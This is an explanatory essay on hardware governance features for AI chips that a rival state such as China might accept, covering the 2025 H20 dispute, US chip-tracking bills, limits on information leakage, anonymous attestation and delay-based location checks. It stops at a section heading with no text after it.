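# AI chip governance features that disclose little and cannot disable chips: designs a rival state such as China might accept

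## AI chip governance features and why China distrusts them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), designed for training and running AI models. A governance feature is a function in or around such a chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use. An exporting state can use these features to learn whether its chips have reached buyers it forbids. States that have agreed to limit AI development could use them to prove to one another that they are keeping the agreement. The United States is close to writing export checks into law, but treaty checks exist only as proposals. A worthwhile treaty would have to include China, which has already quarrelled in public with an American company over what the company's chips might report and who might be able to switch them off.

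### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia, the American designer of the most widely used AI chips, about its H20 chip. Nvidia had reduced the H20's performance to comply with US export rules and keep selling in China. The US government had still restricted the chip earlier that year, and had allowed exports again only weeks before the summons.

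According to the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC was concerned about "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 computing chip". A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal controls. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have tracking and location functions. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technology was already mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

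The official English versions are a little softer than that of Geopolitechs, which says the chips were "exposed for having serious security issues". The text from the state news agency Xinhua, which Yicai ran as *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), says only that they are "alleged" to pose serious risks. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, goes directly from the allegation to the American proposals for "tracking and positioning" functions. In every version, the CAC was repeating other people's claims. It described no test of an H20 and no suspicious signal from one. It used the American policy debate as its evidence, and Geopolitechs identifies this as what was new about the case.

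The CAC summoned Nvidia under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, each of which lets regulators call in a company and order it to fix a risk. A summons is not a penalty in Chinese law, and Geopolitechs expected fines of at most 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a firm of Nvidia's size. A formal cybersecurity review was the more serious threat. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and private firms with no such duty became wary too.

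Nvidia answered the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. On 5 August, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a kill switch in hardware is a permanent flaw that any hostile party may learn to use. It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and for which the government would have kept access to the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the mere existence of the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia did consider software that monitors a chip acceptable, so long as the customer knows of it and consents.

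On the day the denial appeared, an American official confirmed that Washington was looking for better ways to track chips and was discussing "the types of software or physical changes you could make", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A week later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The same month, Reuters reported that US authorities had been hiding tracking devices in some shipments of AI hardware to catch diversion to China, as TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* recounts. Those devices travelled with the goods and were not part of any chip's circuitry, so they do not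 support the CAC's allegation about the H20, but they do show that the US is willing to track AI hardware without telling the recipient.

It is hard to tell how far the CAC believed its own case. Beijing had commercial reasons to cool demand for the H20. Two members of the US cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called it a fourth-generation product and argued that selling it would hold back Huawei, China's leading chip designer, which likely made it less attractive to Chinese officials. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that Beijing will present even limited tracking as American overreach and as another reason to buy Chinese chips. If distrust is mainly an instrument of industrial policy, redesigning the chips will not remove it. But a Chinese security official could also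 hold the suspicion sincerely, because the White House's AI Action Plan, released a week before the summons, proposed using location features to "ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern", and China is the main country of concern.

### Clusters, compute and signed claims

What a governance feature could report depends on how developers use AI chips. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster, with links fast enough for all of them to work on one task. The links are as important as the chips because each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model and must exchange results with the others every few seconds or faster. With the usual training methods, the same chips connected over the ordinary internet would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

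Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. From the hardware side it is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually reached × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform roughly 3.1 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). The total can also be calculated from the model. Training most current language models takes about six operations for each adjustable number in the model per unit of text it reads, so a model with 400 billion such numbers and 13 trillion units of text also requires about 3.1 × 10^25. Because both methods give about the same total, an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can estimate the scale of the training without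 seeing the model or the text.

Under an agreement that limited training compute or cluster size, each state would be both a prover, which must show that its own chips comply, and a verifier, which checks the other states' claims. Provers want to disclose as little as possible, so governance features should follow a rule of minimal disclosure and release only the information the agreement needs. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, for example, a feature would need to show that a run stayed under the cap, but not the name of the laboratory, the address of the building or the purpose of the model.

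A chip can contribute to such a proof through attestation, a statement about the device signed with a key stored inside it. In a typical scheme, the maker places a secret key in a small isolated circuit, the root of trust, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running (the low-level software that operates the hardware), signs the fingerprint and random number together, and sends them back. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against the one expected for approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from recording a valid answer and reusing it later.

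A valid attestation shows only that something holding the key signed the statement. An attacker who cuts open a chip and reads out its key can sign with an ordinary computer, and if the maker certifies a key that was never in a chip, the verifier cannot tell. The chip's owner has a different concern, which is that the root of trust may do more than sign. It is a circuit the owner cannot inspect, running code that someone else approved. Nvidia issues the certificates for its own chips, so a Chinese owner who relies on their attestations depends on an American company and on what American law can compel it to do.

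Current attestation mostly establishes which device is responding and what firmware it runs. To report on use, some engineers propose a guarantee processor, a second processor beside the AI chip that monitors the chip's activity and signs claims about it, such as that it performed a certain number of operations this month or exchanged data with no more than a given number of other chips. An owner could cheat by rewiring the connection between the two, so the proposals put both inside a secure enclosure, a casing that detects or resists tampering. In one common design, sensors in the casing cause the signing key to be erased when someone breaks in, and the device can never again produce a valid claim.

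To be useful, a guarantee processor needs the kind of access to a chip that a spy would also want. It has to see enough of the chip's activity to count it accurately, and in some designs it can also restrict what the chip does. The chip's owner is not allowed to open the enclosure to check what else is inside.

### Four fears

Chinese objections often use a single term, such as "backdoors", for at least four separate harms that have different remedies. For example, a chip that nobody can disable from abroad may still send its location abroad, and a chip that sends out only a number may still need a permit to start. The Chinese record also supports some of these harms better than others.

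China's objection to location tracking is the best documented. The CAC named tracking in its summons and traced the idea to the US Congress. A map of a country's AI chips would show where its main AI laboratories are, and perhaps its military's, which would help an enemy choose targets for sabotage or bombing. Location reports from chips brought into China in breach of US rules would also expose the smugglers and their customers, which is the American purpose.

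The summons is equally explicit about remote disablement, which means stopping or slowing a chip from outside by sending a command or withholding permission. This fear has the most immediate consequences, because a foreign government could disrupt any industry or defences that a state had built on imported chips. Other countries have similar concerns. CSIS points out that Spain and Portugal, both US treaty allies, and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concern that the US could control it through its embedded software.

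There is less on record about Chinese fears that chips could reveal their workloads, meaning what a chip is computing and for whom. On 21 July 2025, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that makers of some foreign chips, devices and software might have planted backdoors that would let them signal a device to "collect specified data and send it back". The ministry was writing about electronics in general, and its other examples were cameras and microphones, which a data-centre GPU does not have. It advised people in sensitive posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems and to watch for abnormal traffic. The general fear that hardware could leak data is therefore official. Outsiders have extended it to AI workloads, where a leak might reveal that a cluster is training a weapons model or serving a particular ministry, and this seems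 a safe inference.

Western writers on verification have only inferred that China fears losing model weights, reasoning from what they would mind losing themselves. Weights are the adjustable numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model without the cost of making it. A chip holds weights in its memory while it works, so a component with access to that memory could in principle leak them. Neither the CAC's notice nor the passage of the ministry's warning that Geopolitechs translates mentions weights. CSIS makes a similar point, that any chip which "calls home" creates an opening for surveillance or sabotage, though it is discussing customers of every nationality. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the fear can only concern models that a company or the army keeps private.

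### The American measures

Chinese commentators bring up the Chip Security Act more often than any other measure. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. A companion bill followed in the House, with sponsors including Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and John Moolenaar, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. According to CSIS's summary, the first version gave exporters of the most powerful AI chips 180 days to add location verification. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study stronger mechanisms, including tamper resistance and throttling a chip's functions, and could require them within two years. The drafters avoided kill switches, and CSIS reads the text as forbidding any feature that could disable a chip "without due process". That may reassure buyers in countries such as Germany, but it is less likely to reassure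 Chinese buyers because the process would be American.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), who wants a stricter law, goes through the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The deadline for a basic mechanism has moved from 180 days to one year after enactment. The study of stronger mechanisms is due after two years instead of one. The Secretary of Commerce then "may" require them within a further two years, where the earlier draft had "shall", so nothing beyond the basic mechanism need exist for about four years. The definition of a "chip security mechanism" has also become very wide. It now covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic audits at the buyer's premises, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. An exporter might therefore comply without adding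 any new function to the chip.

American politicians make the bill sound harsher than the committee's text does. Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", and a Chinese official who follows the debate through speeches will get that impression of the bill.

As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law but is well placed to. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators meant to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two others. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips out of China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three on 3 December (Political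 Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Accounts differ on whether chip tracking is technically feasible. Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm. This is the recollection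 of one legislator, who is also a sponsor, but independent experts whom Reuters interviewed for an earlier report agreed with him that the means of tracking chips after sale were readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of what was needed.

Foster's own plans bear more directly on the fear of disablement than anything in the Chip Security Act. The bill Foster described to Reuters in 2025 would have required regulators to write rules preventing chips from booting up without a proper export licence. Foster now intends to introduce legislation in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions without which a chip stops or slows down. No such bill has passed, and a single member of the House does not make American policy. Still, Foster had proposed both "tracking" and "remote shutdown", which the CAC listed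 together in its notice, in the same interview.

While Congress deliberated, Nvidia built its own tracking system. In late 2025 it was privately demonstrating software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, partly from how long its signals took to travel. The software was then planned as an optional update and was originally meant to let owners of large fleets monitor their processors' performance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia named the product Fleet Intelligence and offers it free as an open-source project. It now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

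On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting GPUs to AI developers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The software will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department branch that enforces export controls (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). Nvidia gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

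The rule does not apply inside China, but it still affects Chinese companies, because many of them rent chips in South-East Asia that they cannot legally buy at home. New Commerce Department rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, target this practice. Accounts of their scope differ. Martin describes a licence requirement for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, while TechPowerUp describes one for shipments to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to firms from countries under the ban. Either way, a Chinese developer with a contract in Johor will soon run its models on machines that report to an American vendor for the benefit of an American agency.

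In August 2025, Nvidia defended itself by saying that it offered only software, and only with the user's consent. The November rule still concerns software, and nobody has shown that the software can disable anything. But within sixteen months of Nvidia's denial, consent has become a condition of doing business. Publishing the code helps somewhat, since a neocloud can check what the program collects. But it cannot inspect the underlying firmware and circuitry in the same way, and the CAC alleged that the problem lay there.

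### Exported chips and Chinese chips

Chinese officials' public statements about chip features concern foreign products and American trade law. The CAC was dealing with an import, and the Ministry of State Security with foreign electronics in general. When the Chinese embassy in Washington responded in July 2026 to the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, its spokesperson, Liu Chang, objected to "politicising, weaponising and ideologising economic, trade and sci-tech issues" and to the damage that supply chains would suffer. Liu's complaint was about commerce and did not mention surveillance. None of the three statements responded to an offer of mutual verification, in which American chips would report to China on the same terms. The statements are therefore good evidence of what Beijing will not accept from an American supplier, but weak evidence of what it would refuse in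 a treaty. The two governments did hold talks that touched on AI in September and November 2026, while Congress and the Commerce Department were tightening the rules on chips.

Exported and domestic governance features are easy to confuse because they might use the same circuit. With an exported chip, an American company designs the feature, American law requires it and an American agency receives the report. The Chinese owner has no say in any of this, gets nothing in return and can only refuse to buy. Beijing recommended doing so in August 2025, and trade has since shrunk on both sides. The United States began to license sales of the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, Newsday reported, but Nvidia has since stopped selling them. The company tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

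No American export law will have required governance features in the chips that a treaty verifier would most need to account for in China. Some are older imports. Others came through grey markets, which have brought more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips into the country since 2022, according to estimates cited by CSIS. A growing number are Chinese designs, from Huawei and smaller firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. These chips will report on their own use only if China chooses to build the feature in or add it externally.

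A Chinese-made feature would settle only some of the four fears. The fear of remote disablement would largely disappear, because Chinese engineers would know whether the circuit could receive a command to stop and could leave that function out. The fear of disclosure would remain, because the United States would still need to receive the reports, and a badly designed report would reveal locations and workloads no matter who made the chip. Chinese manufacture would also create a problem for the United States. If a Chinese authority issues the certificates for Chinese chips, it can certify a key held in an ordinary server and use it to sign any totals it likes. If an American authority issues them, China has the same reason for distrust as it had with the H20. Because neither state can safely be given sole control of the root of trust, much of the technical work concerns designs that both sides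 can inspect.

Some Western supporters of a treaty would use export rules to prepare for it. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. He wants the record made compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. This is a reasonable way to enforce export controls, but it may make a treaty harder to reach. It would confirm the Chinese view that verification is export control under another name, and the United States would start negotiations already holding a list that China never agreed to provide.

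A chip designed in China may still be manufactured abroad. Huawei has allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A foundry could in theory add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that does not appear in the designer's drawings. There is no evidence that TSMC did so, but even Chinese engineers who designed a governance feature entirely themselves would have to consider whether the foundry had altered the chip.

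## What each kind of report gives away

How much China revealed under a treaty would depend mainly on what the chips had to report, whoever made them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would minimize the number of people who see each report as well as what it discloses. They also warn that leaks could speed up AI development. A developer that learns of a competitor's breakthrough can copy it, and one that fears a leak may hurry to stay ahead. An agreement intended to slow a race could therefore speed it up if its reports revealed too much.

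### Seven possible reports

An agreement could require anything from a yes-or-no answer to a complete log of what every chip did. The last column of the table shows the most information, in bits, that one report could carry in an assumed format.

| Report | What it reveals directly | What a rival could infer | Bits per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on a threshold | Whether the chips stayed under the limit | Very little from a "yes"; from a "no", a breach and its approximate date | 1 |
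| Total compute | How much arithmetic a training run or a country used | National capacity; the scale of a model; from frequent reports, when large projects start and end | 10 (one of 1,000 bands) |
| Cluster size | How many chips can work on one task | The largest model the owner could train quickly; the opening of a new facility | 4.4 (nearest power of two, up to a million) |
| Chip count | How many chips the country has | National capacity; smuggled imports; the output of domestic factories | 24 (exact count, up to 16.8 million) |
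| Location | Where each chip is, within the method's precision | Sites of laboratories and perhaps of military projects; cluster sizes; targets for sabotage | 16 per chip (squares 100 km wide, covering the Earth) |
| Workload type | Whether chips are training a model, serving one to users or doing other work | National priorities; an approaching release, when training gives way to serving | 2 (four categories) |
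| Full logs | Nearly everything the chips did, and when | Model designs, training methods and customers; possibly the weights | No fixed limit |

A rival can easily use a national compute total to estimate how many AI chips a state has. Suppose a state reports that its AI chips performed 3 × 10^27 operations in a quarter. Each chip in the earlier training example performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so the state must have about a million such chips in constant use, or more of them in partial use. The rival can compare this figure with its own estimates from trade records and satellite images. If the reported total implies many more chips, the state has either smuggled in more than the rival thought or become better at making them.

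More frequent reports add information about timing. A quarterly total hides most of what happened within the quarter. If a cluster's weekly total jumps from 20 to 90 per cent of its maximum, stays there for twelve weeks and then drops, its owner has probably just trained a large model, and a rival can guess when it will be released. Hourly counts from every chip would also reveal the type of workload, even if the agreement didn't require owners to report it. O'Gara and colleagues list steady use at near-peak speed among the signs that distinguish the largest training runs from other work.

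Location reports also reveal more than where chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a regulator who can locate chips can also find large groups of them running in one region and roughly estimate the size of the model they are training. Its example is the reporting threshold in an American executive order of October 2023, which was 10^20 operations per second. A group of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would reach it.

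A report of workload type is short, but the device that produces it may need access to much more information. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it is unclear whether a monitor could classify workloads from a chip's performance counters or would need to read the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights.

### The limit on leakage

Any report with N possible values lets its recipient distinguish at most N situations, so it carries at most log2(N) bits. A series of T such reports has N^T possible sequences, so it carries at most T × log2(N) bits. These limits hold even if someone hides data in the reports, because no encoding can increase the number of possible sequences.

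A weekly yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a year of answers carries at most 52 bits. If 100,000 chips each send a 32-bit counter every hour, their reports over the 8,760 hours in a year can carry 100,000 × 8,760 × 32 bits, or about 28 billion bits (3.5 gigabytes).

The weights of a large model are much bigger than either figure. The model with 400 billion adjustable numbers in the earlier example takes up 6.4 trillion bits if each number takes 16. A spy who could choose every weekly answer would need about 120 billion years to send it, or about 230 years through the hourly counters. A small model could be sent much faster. If it has 7 billion numbers compressed to 4 bits each, it takes up 3.5 gigabytes and would fit into one year of counters. A state that worries about its weights leaking therefore has good reason to insist on few reports with few possible values.

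The bound protects short secrets much less. Many systems encrypt stored data with a 256-bit key. If a rival had already stolen an encrypted copy of a model, a malicious chip could send the key within five years through weekly yes-or-no answers.

The number of bits in a report also doesn't measure how sensitive it is. "Has the army trained a model above 10^27 FLOP?" takes one bit to answer, and a government might guard that bit more closely than gigabytes of temperature readings. Information theory can measure how surprising an answer is. If the verifier was already 99 per cent sure of a "yes", a "yes" conveys only about 0.015 bits and a "no" about 6.6. But a surprising answer may still be worthless to a rival, so negotiators would have to judge the sensitivity of each item themselves.

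The bound also has to cover everything about a message that can vary. If a chip can skip a report, a yes-or-no report has three possible values, and a year of weekly reports carries up to 82 bits. If the chip can choose the second of the week when it reports, the timing adds about 19 bits to each report, and the yearly maximum rises above 1,000 bits. The prover can remove the timing information by having its own computer hold each report until a fixed time.

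### How a chip signs a report

The attestation outlined earlier depends on a short calculation. In one common method of signing, it works as follows:

1. **Device key.** The root of trust picks a secret random number x and calculates a public key, y = g^x, where g is a fixed public value. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical system in which calculating y from x is easy but no known method can recover x from y in a reasonable time. O'Gara and colleagues prefer to have the chip generate its own key, because a factory that generates keys and copies them into chips might keep a list.
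2. **Certificate.** The maker certifies y, usually along with the chip's model and serial number.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the random number that ties the report to this request, a property that *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, calls freshness.
4. **Signature.** The chip picks another random number, r, and calculates E = g^r. It then hashes the report, the challenge and E together into a number c, and calculates s = r + c × x. It sends the report with E and s.
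5. **Check.** The verifier calculates c for itself and tests whether g^s equals E × y^c. The two sides match for an honest signature because g^(r + cx) is the same as g^r × (g^x)^c. Without x, nobody can find an s that passes, and changing one digit of the report changes c and spoils the match.

The random numbers in a signature can carry hidden data. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, studied signing by the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. Other researchers had proposed a repair to the TPM's signing commands that added a random number, chosen by the chip, to each signature. A tampered chip could have used that number to send any data, including its secret key. If the number is 256 bits long, the weekly report with a one-bit answer can carry 257 bits, and an encryption key can leak in one week instead of five years.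 Camenisch and colleagues designed commands that provably close this channel, and the industry group that maintains the TPM standard adopted some of them. Some other signing methods allow only one valid signature for each message and key, so the chip cannot hide data in its choice of signature. An agreement that promised one bit a week would have to specify one of these solutions.

An ordinary certificate also identifies the chip. The same public key accompanies every report, so the verifier can follow one chip for its whole life. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the public keys in a registry and checking them against a record of who owns each chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise says that on-chip features would need a way to track ownership. CNAS argues that none of this requires secret monitoring,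 which is true of the owner's data and code. But even if a report contained only a yes or a no, a verifier with access to the registry could connect it to a serial number, a sale and a customer.

The maker also keeps some influence after the sale, because it can withdraw a chip's certificate. Withdrawal would not disable the chip, but its owner could no longer prove compliance. An American maker, on Washington's orders, could make China appear to be breaching a treaty by withdrawing the certificates of compliant chips.

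### Hiding which chip signed

An early solution was to give the chip a new key for each transaction and have a trusted intermediary certify it. The intermediary would know which chip the key belonged to, but the verifier would not. Ge and Tate object that the intermediary has to take part every time a chip makes a new key, and that a dishonest or hacked one can destroy everyone's privacy. The idea would work even less well between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed proposal for guarantee processors, says it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust.

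Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) does not need the intermediary. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen devised it for the TPM, which some critics had called a threat to privacy. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) describes the original version in two stages, joining and signing.

To join, which it does only once, a chip creates a secret and sends a disguised form of it to an issuer, which could be the maker or a public authority. The issuer sends back a random number encrypted so that only a particular genuine chip can decrypt it, and a correct reply shows that the chip applying is that one. The chip also proves that it constructed the disguised secret properly. The issuer then signs the disguised secret, and the chip removes the disguise from the result to get its credential, which is the issuer's signature on a secret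 the issuer has never seen.

To sign a report, the chip sends a newly disguised copy of its credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the copy contains a valid credential without revealing anything else. The chip binds the report and the challenge into the proof. Because the disguise is different each time, the verifier learns only that one of the chips that joined has signed. Even the issuer, which plays no part in signing, cannot trace the signature by searching its records.

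Manufacturers have put DAA into many devices. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 million computers contained the version of the TPM that had to support it, but also a claim that owners had switched on only 5 per cent of these modules. Nobody has yet shown that DAA would work for AI chips. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues' *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* is a draft that fits DAA into the IETF's general framework for attestation. It was last revised in March 2026 and has since expired without becoming a standard.

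DAA hides a chip only among the others that have joined the same group. If a group contained only 2,000 chips of a new Huawei model, any report from it would reveal that the owner had access to that model. Unusual figures can also reveal a chip's type, for example when only one type is fast enough to have performed the reported number of operations. Physical differences may also distinguish chips of the same type. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel used hardware fingerprints to recognise individual GPUs, with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. They want fingerprints to replace keys that an owner might extract, but the same technique could undo anonymity if reports included detailed measurements of a chip's behaviour.

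### One pseudonym for each period

Complete anonymity would make cheating easy. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips, and each must report its total computation every month. The state uses 40,000 of them for a forbidden training run and sends no reports from those chips. Instead, it has 40,000 of the others, which have done little work, report twice. The verifier receives 100,000 validly signed reports showing a low total. Ordinary certificates would expose this immediately because 40,000 serial numbers would appear twice.

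DAA has an option that solves most of this. The two sides agree on a label for each report, called a basename, such as "total compute, March 2027". The chip hashes the label into a number h, includes the pseudonym h^x in its signature, where x is again its secret, and proves that it used the right x. A chip that reports twice in March produces the same pseudonym both times, so the verifier discards the second report and counts each chip once. The label changes in April, and without x nobody can work out which March pseudonym belonged to the same chip, so the verifier cannot track a chip from month to month.

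If a verifier used the same label for compute reports and cluster reports, it could match the two for every chip. Smyth and colleagues therefore recommend building labels from the name of the service, the type of signature and the dates between which the label is valid, so that a signer can see what it is agreeing to. They also found a flaw in the original DAA. A chip also produced a pseudonym when it joined, and the issuer knew which chip it was at that point. If the issuer and the verifier used the same label, that pseudonym was identical to the one in the chip's reports and identified the chip. An American agency that both issued credentials and checked reports could have exploited this. The repair adds one digit to the label when a chip joins and a different digit when it reports, and needs no new hardware. An automated proof tool confirmed the repaired version, but in a model that assumes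 the underlying cryptography is perfect.

The issuer remains the weak point. DAA keeps a chip anonymous even from a hostile issuer, but it detects duplicates only if the issuer is honest, because a dishonest issuer can give one chip any number of credentials. If China issued credentials for its own chips, it could do this and make the trick with the 40,000 silent chips work again. If the United States were the issuer, it could not trace reports, but it would see every chip join, so it would learn how many chips China had and could refuse to admit some of them. Requiring both states to sign each credential would prevent the extra credentials, but each state would then learn the number of chips and could block new ones.

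In k-times anonymous authentication, a stricter kind of anonymous signature, a user stays anonymous for up to k uses and becomes identifiable after that. An agreement could set k to one for each reporting period, so a duplicate report would identify its sender. For a state, that threat adds little to simply discarding duplicates, since the verifier mainly needs a correct count. The research is still useful because a large quantum computer could recover x from today's public keys and pseudonyms, so a verifier that kept old reports might one day be able to link them. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) presents a version designed to resist quantum computers, which also lets an operator admit and remove members.

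Even with pseudonyms, the verifier learns how many chips reported. Petrie and colleagues would avoid this by combining the signed claims of many devices into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a stated number of operations to train. The verifier would then see neither the individual reports nor the exact total. But both states would have to trust the guarantee processors that combined the claims, because the verifier could no longer check the addition.

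### Delay-based location checks

A location check uses the same keys but depends on how quickly the chip replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 km from Singapore and cannot be in China. Each landmark defines a circle that contains the chip, so using several narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

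A single ping can therefore only establish a chip's maximum distance, as Transformer notes. Signals take indirect routes and wait at busy routers, which enlarges the circles in which the chip could be. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the landmarks. GPS is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but it often fails inside data centres, and equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals.

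Cheating on a delay check is harder but possible. Slowing the reply only makes a chip look farther away, which raises suspicion. A direct private fibre line can make the chip look nearer to a system that assumes normal internet delays, though the signal still cannot travel faster than light. The most complete way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and load it into a computer near the landmark while the chip runs somewhere else.

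The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in September 2026. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only delay checks and physical inspections pass. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Even so, CSET says that delay checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and expects them mainly to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs.

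CSET was assessing export enforcement, and the system it recommends would suit a treaty badly. It wants a single body to know the intended location of every chip, even after resale, and a third party certified by the US Commerce Department to run the servers. Under a treaty, that would show a US-approved operator where China's AI industry keeps its chips. Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies outside the United States is already a step in this direction.

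A limit on compute can be checked without location data, because an operation counts the same in Beijing as in Guizhou. If reports omit location, however, the verifier cannot use them to choose a site to inspect or to notice that chips have moved to a third country, and it must find out by other means whether the reports cover all the chips. The prover keeps its sites secret and can also keep its data centres offline, because a compute report can be saved to a disk and delivered a week later. A location check needs a reply within milliseconds over a live connection, which O'Gara and colleagues recognise as a problem for data centres that stay off the internet for security.

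### Network addresses and relays

A report without a location field may still reveal where it came from. Anything a chip sends over the internet carries a network address, which commercial databases link to companies and regions, and the message's route gives further clues. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using addresses and routes to confirm the results of delay checks, and a verifier could use them just as easily on compute reports. The address might show only the city or the cloud company, but that could be enough to locate a large cluster in a remote province.

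The prover's state could remove these clues by running a relay. At the start of each period, the verifier would publish one challenge for all chips. The chips would sign their reports and send them to the relay over domestic networks. The relay would remove the addresses, make the messages the same length, shuffle them and send the whole batch at an agreed time. The verifier would see only the relay's address, and any delay it measured would indicate only the relay's location. The chips would need to share a single challenge because a verifier that sent each site a different number could recognise the site from the signed reply.

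China could operate such a relay without the United States having to trust the relay. It has no device keys, so it cannot forge a report or alter one without invalidating the signature. It could discard inconvenient reports, but if the two sides had agreed how many chips must report, the verifier would notice the shortfall. China could also check the format of each message before it left the country. This would catch unexpected extra data, but not data hidden in a signature's random numbers or in signals on other cables. The companies that own the chips might like the arrangement less, since their own government could read every report.

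## Reporting total training compute

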